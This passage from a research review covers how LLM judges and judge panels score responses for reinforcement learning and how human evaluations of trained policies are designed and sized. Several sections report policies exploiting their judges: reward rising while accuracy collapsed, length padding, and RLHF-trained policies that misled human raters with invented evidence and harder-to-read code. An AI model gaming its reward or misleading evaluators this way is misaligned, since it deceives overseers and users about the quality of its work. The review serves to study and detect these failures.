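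Leung and colleagues then compared eight judges, including two of the original six. Judges with similar overall scores made different mistakes. On factual support, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.65 and 0.67 on F1, which combines precision and recall. But GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected only 18% and approved more citations overall than it should have. The two judges would probably give a policy different incentives, but Leung and colleagues did not train any policies.

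Reward noise might be reduced either by combining judges that disagree or by choosing judges that agree closely. Choosing for agreement is risky, because judges can agree by making the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. For example, if three judges each give a response an 8, we can't tell from the scores whether it deserves an 8, or deserves a 5 and every judge scored it three points too high.

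Unanimous verdicts also need checking. In Kohli's MNLI test, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Leung and colleagues' reviewer confirmed the 870 unanimous verdicts, but reviewing an existing verdict may catch fewer mistakes than labelling the item without seeing the verdict. A builder can send split verdicts to people or a stronger judge, along with a random sample of unanimous ones to look for shared errors.

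### Robust averages against corrupted judges

Judges often score several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Taking a separate median for each quality can miss a judge whose scores look plausible one at a time but make no sense together. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' lists of scores. They compute it in four steps:

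1. Start with the mean of the judges' lists.
2. Give each judge a weight of one divided by the distance between its list and the current estimate.
3. Use the weighted mean as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

Judges whose scores are far from the others' get little weight. If each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the method offers nothing new.

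Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three open models on existing responses with reference scores. They replaced each judge's scores on a response with corrupted ones at a fixed rate, independently of the other judges. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the reference scores that gives extra weight to large errors. The figures for random extremes and scores far off the scale come from HelpSteer 2, where people rated responses from 0 to 4.

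| Corrupted scores | Geometric median compared with mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros, as after a parsing failure | Within 0.3 |
| True scores turned upside down | Within 0.3 |
| Lowest or highest score at random for each quality | 1.18 against about 1.45, at a 30% rate |
| Numbers far outside the scale | About 9.2 against 4,951, at a 40% rate |

Taking a separate median for each quality did about as well as the geometric median, except with random extremes, where it did worse. The most dramatic result has little practical value, because scores with an error of 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 are also useless, and code that rejects scores outside the scale would prevent the problem.

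Without injected corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. When the injected errors were unbiased noise, the mean was slightly better. The geometric median breaks down when at least two of the three judges fail on the same response. If each judge fails independently 30% of the time, this happens for 21.6% of responses.

Natural parsing failures were much rarer, averaging 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on the multilingual HelpSteer 3, though the smallest judge failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3. A robust average therefore protects against isolated failures with little downside. Acharya and colleagues corrupted each judge separately, so their experiments provide little evidence about biases that several judges share.

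### Learning how much weight to give each judge

Developers with preference data can also train a small model to combine the judges' scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges, each rating one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the study did not test the method on real people's preferences.

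Two combiners, a small neural network and a generalized additive model, were trained on 2,000 prompts and answers, with a fifth held out for testing. The additive model transforms the scores using a separate smooth curve for each judge, then adds the results. The network explained 57.8% of the variance in the target scores and the additive model 57.5%, compared with 49.8% for the plain mean and 35.3% for the best single judge.

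A linear rescaling reached 54.4%, more than half of the improvement over the plain mean. GRPO cancels any such rescaling of the average score, so the gain for training is probably smaller than the reported gain.

Sprejer and colleagues simulated contaminated judges by making them too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to give extreme scores, without changing how they ranked responses. The variance explained by the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned combiners remained fairly stable. The researchers attribute this stability to the combiners learning each judge's scale. Learning the scale would not protect against a change in a judge's behaviour after the combiner has been trained, such as when the policy finds a new phrase that the judge overrates.

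Contaminated preferences did more damage. The combiners still explained over half of the variance when the ratings of 30% of the characters contained random errors. Explained variance fell below 40% when half the characters rated consistently too high or too low, or squeezed their ratings from a range of 0–10 into 2–8. Some of this loss may come from predicting scores on the wrong scale, which matters less to GRPO than ranking responses wrongly.

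Learned weights can also remove a safeguard. The harmlessness judge was among the least influential in the additive model, so a policy trained on the combined score might become more harmful with little loss of reward. A builder can prevent this by keeping safety as a separate requirement.

Better weighting cannot recover information that the whole panel lacks. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. A method that accounted for correlations between judges closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another test. Gupta and Joshi describe better results for CARE, which models the causes of shared errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two short strings that cause judges to wrongly approve a response.

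### Training a policy on a panel's reward

Few experiments train a policy on reward from a panel of judges. Gupta and Joshi note that neither CARE nor the methods in Kohli's study had been tested in reinforcement learning, and Afrin and Shihab report only an exploratory pilot with DPO.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a panel of judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. The panel consisted of the policy itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each judge received a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average logarithm of the probabilities the judges assigned to "Yes".

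This average gives a single low score considerable influence. If three judges give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.29, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.68. Even so, the policy learned to exploit the panel by finding patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the answer was wrong. The reward was smoother than when the policy was its only judge, but in a long training run accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising.

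Occasionally showing a single judge the correct answer helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to one judge and showed it the correct answer in 1% of its evaluations, accuracy declined only slightly late in training. At 10%, accuracy remained stable. They did not test this on open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer to show the judge. The nearest equivalent would be to have people check a small, regular sample of the policy's new responses and use their verdicts as the reward for that sample.

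## Testing with people whether the trained policy is better

A policy can get a high win rate by exploiting its judge, and a judge kept out of training may make the same errors, as happened with the formula that Liu and colleagues' policy learned. A builder can only find out whether people prefer the new responses by asking them.

### Why a second judge cannot settle the question

Developers without human verdicts often repeat an evaluation with an LLM judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much this helps. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Nine models had written the responses, and five LLM judges compared each pair in both orders.

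The judges agreed little with the voters on single comparisons (median Cohen's kappa 0.22). Such disagreements could still cancel out in a ranking of the nine models, and Han and Kim had predicted a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking. The median was 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72).

The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of models for which the votes showed a clear winner. It gives the number of these pairs where the judge also found a clear winner, and how often the judge and the voters picked the same model.

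| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Matching winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Nine models form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge ordered two pairs differently from the voters, while 0.67 means six pairs and 0.17 means fifteen. The five-judge majority ordered four pairs differently, so it did worse than the two best judges. Kohli's panel of nine also failed to beat its best member on most tests.

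Agreement between two judges from different companies was informative only when one of them was poor. Flash-Lite and Haiku picked the same winner in all 23 pairs, including the one where the voters disagreed with them. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a developer could not tell which of these situations applied.

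Collecting more verdicts did not help either. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not reliably find the voters' winner on eight of the 23 pairs, and Luna did not on 16. With Flash-Lite or Haiku, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs. Some of this error was a preference for particular companies' models. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges, made by the same company, ranked it fourth. But Haiku, also made by that company, rated the company's models lower than the voters did, so a builder cannot predict from a judge's maker whether the judge will favor that maker's models.

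Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results. Each comparison has only one vote, so part of the low agreement comes from the voters. When all three of the cheaper judges chose a winner, they all contradicted the vote in 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, that figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or these voters may have made unusual choices. Han and Kim cite a similar result from the Arena team: when twelve judges were unanimous, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

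LLM judges can be less accurate at comparing a model with human writers than at ranking models. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories with a language model. The method picked the story that people preferred in 94% of pairs when models wrote both stories, but in only 54% when a person wrote one of them. A policy's rise in such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that it writes as well as a person.

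Past human votes can partly correct a judge. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses judges' comparisons to estimate the score a new model would get from human votes, based on older models that have both human votes and judges' comparisons. Its intervals contained the actual human score for 14 of 20 models. This approach is difficult to apply to a policy in training, because votes on older responses cannot show how people will react to a habit the policy has just learned.

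Judges are still useful for frequent checks between human studies, as long as fresh human verdicts confirm that they still agree with people.

### Setting up the comparison

A human study of a trained policy can follow these steps:

1. Write down the main comparison, the number of verdicts, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding data before anyone rates a response.
2. Collect new prompts from the intended users, and keep them out of both training and the choice of checkpoint.
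3. Generate responses from the trained policy, the untrained policy and a policy trained with a rival reward, using the same settings and tools.
4. Hide the names, use the same visual format for all responses, and randomize which one appears on the left.
5. Recruit people who can judge the task, and test the instructions on a small batch.
6. Have each person choose independently, with some pairs going to two people.
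7. Report wins, ties and losses with an interval, the length of the responses, and the agreement between raters.

If raters prefer the trained policy to the untrained one, training helped, but a simpler reward might have helped as much. To test whether the fixed anchors were worth using, the builder also needs to compare the trained policy with a second one trained on pointwise scores, with the same prompts, judge and number of judge calls.

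Response length needs its own analysis because training often changes it. Suppose the trained policy wins 57% of 600 comparisons. It wins 60% of the 500 in which its response is longer and 40% of the 100 in which its response is shorter. A policy whose only advantage was length could produce this pattern. If it won 57% in both groups, length would be an unlikely explanation. A builder can also give both policies the same word limit or compare only responses of similar length. Dropping the other pairs changes which prompts the test covers, so readers need the full result too.

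The raters' expertise should fit the task closely. Chen and colleagues, who worked with lawyers on the Thomson models, advise matching raters to tasks by specialty, since an experienced tax lawyer may be a poor judge of an answer about securities. They also recommend a practice round with many difficult cases, in which experts label responses independently, then discuss their differences and revise the instructions, with a neutral expert settling any deadlock.

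That procedure suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a cited case supports a claim. Raters comparing two stories should not try to agree on a preference through discussion, because this would hide real differences in taste and make their verdicts depend on one another.

Agreement between raters shows how much of a preference is shared. If each response wins about half the time, two raters would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, Cohen's kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.3. Low agreement may mean that the responses are equally good, that tastes differ or that some raters are careless. Including a few pairs with one obviously bad response can identify the careless raters.

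A plan fixed in advance prevents a builder from trying several ways of counting ties and reporting the most favourable one. It also makes later changes visible. Han and Kim changed their rule for the five-judge majority after seeing some results, but they disclosed the change and none of their hypotheses depended on it.

### How many comparisons it takes

To distinguish a true preference p from an even split, the approximate number of independent comparisons is

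n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a preference of size p (80% power). The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when both responses are equally likely to win.

The formula gives about 785 comparisons for detecting a 55% preference, about 200 for 60%, and about 4,900 for 52%. With 785 comparisons, the observed win rate has to exceed 53.5% to count as a clear difference, which happens four times out of five when the true rate is 55%. If raters call 10% of pairs a tie and the analysis leaves those out, detecting a 55% preference takes about 870 pairs.

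Many published checks are much smaller. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used 150 prompts to compare a seven-billion-parameter policy before and after reinforcement learning, and describes this human comparison as a small internal diagnostic. If people truly prefer the trained policy 55% of the time, 150 independent comparisons have only a 23% chance of producing a clear result. They would have to prefer it about 61% of the time for that chance to reach 80%.

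Repeated verdicts on the same prompt add less information than verdicts on new prompts, because an unusually good response wins with most of the people who read it. The correction is the same as for a panel of judges: with m people per pair and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the required number of verdicts grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The example with 65% agreement has a correlation of about 0.3. With five people per pair, the factor is 2.2, so the study needs about 1,730 verdicts on 345 prompts, compared with 785 verdicts on 785 prompts with one person per pair. Since raters usually cost more than prompts, most pairs should go to one person. Having two people judge 150 of the pairs is enough to estimate their agreement rate to within about eight percentage points.

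Repeated verdicts from the same person cause a similar problem. Someone who likes bullet points will favour a policy that uses them on every prompt. Suppose this gives any two verdicts from the same person a correlation of 0.02. If each person judges 50 pairs, the factor is 1.98, and the study needs about 1,550 verdicts from 31 people. Ten people would be too few however many pairs they judged, because their verdicts would be worth at most 10/0.02 = 500 independent ones.

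The analysis must account for these repetitions, for example by resampling whole prompts and whole raters many times and measuring how much the win rate varies. The resulting confidence interval applies only to the two policies that people compared. To conclude that one reward generally trains better policies than another, a builder has to train several policies with each reward, as Chang and colleagues did with their image generators.

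### What people thought of the trained policies

The most relevant evidence for fixed anchors comes from *Tournament Style RL*, where people in a blind comparison preferred the outputs of policies trained with them. The paper's summary doesn't give the number of participants or how often they preferred these outputs, so the result is evidence that fixed anchors help but doesn't show by how much.

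In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report human ratings that contradict a language-model judge. They trained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO, using a different reward for each. Their own reward, PrefBERT, is a 150-million-parameter network that predicts a response's quality from the response and a reference answer. GRM, a larger reward model, was trained on preferences between responses and used no reference. Two older measures score a response's similarity to the reference, ROUGE-L in wording and BERTScore in meaning.

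Four of the researchers rated responses to 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 without seeing the models' names. GPT-4 had rated responses to the full test set on the same scale.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 72 billion parameters | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 |
| Trained with GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
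| Untrained, 3 billion parameters | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Trained with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Trained with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Trained to imitate references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

People rated the policy trained with GRM well below the untrained model, although GPT-4 rated it clearly above the untrained model and almost equal to the policy trained with PrefBERT. The GRM policy had learned to write until it reached the length limit, and the raters found its answers too wordy.

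The gain from training with PrefBERT is less certain. People gave the trained model an overall rating of 3.36, only 0.15 above the untrained model. But its ratings on the three sets of prompts were 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, and the overall average cannot be lower than all three. If the separate ratings are right, the gain is closer to 0.3. The share of responses rated 4 or higher rose from 38% to 51%.

The win rates that Li and colleagues calculated from the human evaluation show yet another pattern. PrefBERT's policy had a win rate of 17.4%, barely ahead of ROUGE-L's at 17.1%. The GRM policy's win rate was 14.8%, above the untrained model's 12.6%, although the GRM policy's average rating was much lower. The human evidence therefore favours PrefBERT but does not establish how much better its policy is.

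The researchers could also have recognized their own policy's responses by their formatting or length, even though the model names were hidden. About 81% of the PrefBERT policy's responses used formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 29% of the untrained model's, and the GRM policy's responses were several times as long as most others. Ratings of plain-text responses by people outside the project would provide stronger evidence.

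The Thomson study collected far more data, but on a broader question. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks, about two thirds of them legal, based on how they would use a language model at work. For each task, they saw two anonymous responses in random order, one from Thomson and the other from one of five rival systems. They preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 29% to 33%.

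Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the rivals could search the web. When Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with a version that lacked the legal tools, the experts preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%. This margin is about as large as the one over rival systems, so the tools may explain much of Thomson's legal advantage. The published comparison does not include the open model Thomson was trained from, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

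The experts also rated individual qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. In the legal results, Thomson's answers scored 5 to 10 points higher than its rivals' for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness. The differences for legal soundness ranged from −1.2 to +2.4 points. Longer answers may account for some of the advantage in completeness, but the published breakdown leaves out the ratings of length.

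Results on general questions were closer. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, Thomson won 43% and lost 40%. If the tasks were evenly divided among the five rivals, about 205 general questions involved Terra, and the three-point lead has a margin of error of at least ±12 points. The experts nevertheless rated Terra's answers 9.3 points more useful on these questions, a difference that would not appear in a count of wins and losses.

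### What raters reward and what they miss

People's choices are the right measure when the goal is a story that readers enjoy. But for medical or legal advice, people may prefer the more harmful response. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that the larger judges may have disagreed with Arena voters because the judges gave more weight to correctness than to presentation.

In an older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training can widen the gap between what people approve and what is correct. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For stories, they used one reward model trained on general preferences and another trained on people's judgments of similar answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests,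 which resembled the checks that raters wrote themselves.

Thirty-five readers and ten programming students judged whether answers were correct, without knowing whether the policy had produced them before or after training. After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but accuracy hardly changed. On questions that both policies got wrong, readers accepted 41% of the answers before training with the task-specific reward model and 65% after. For programs, this false-positive rate rose by 18 points.

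The raters described how the policies misled them. Wrong answers about stories came with invented or selective evidence, and wrong programs became harder to read while still passing the raters' own tests. On programs, the raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with actual correctness. High agreement between raters can therefore include shared mistakes, as it can with LLM judges.

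Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this effect. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The policy received only its beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. This setup could teach the policy to sound right but not to answer correctly.

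They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time using a newer policy with a longer context window and giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they withheld the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of policy may explain part of the difference. They did not test the other reward model or repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

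The criticism weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but the original human results still matter for judges that cannot check facts. A judge that scores a research report without its sources has a similar limitation to the reward model, which was not given the story. The raters did have the story, but three minutes was too little time to read it properly, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens.

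Wen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long. But the ratings of the 710-word answers show that length does not always help. A longer answer may seem more thorough until its length becomes tiresome.

Giving raters the sources and enough time to use them addresses part of the problem. It also helps to measure preference and correctness separately. A different person can check a sample of the factual claims without seeing the raters' preferences. If the trained policy wins 58% of comparisons but makes twice as many false claims, the builder needs both figures to decide whether to use it.

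A builder can also measure whether training has made mistakes harder to notice. One way is to insert the same kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or date, into responses from both the trained and the untrained policy, keeping each policy's style. Raters who do not know which responses contain errors then mark any they find. If they miss 20% of the errors in the untrained policy's responses and 40% in the trained policy's, the new style makes mistakes harder to notice, and part of the trained policy's lead in the preference test may come from errors that raters missed.
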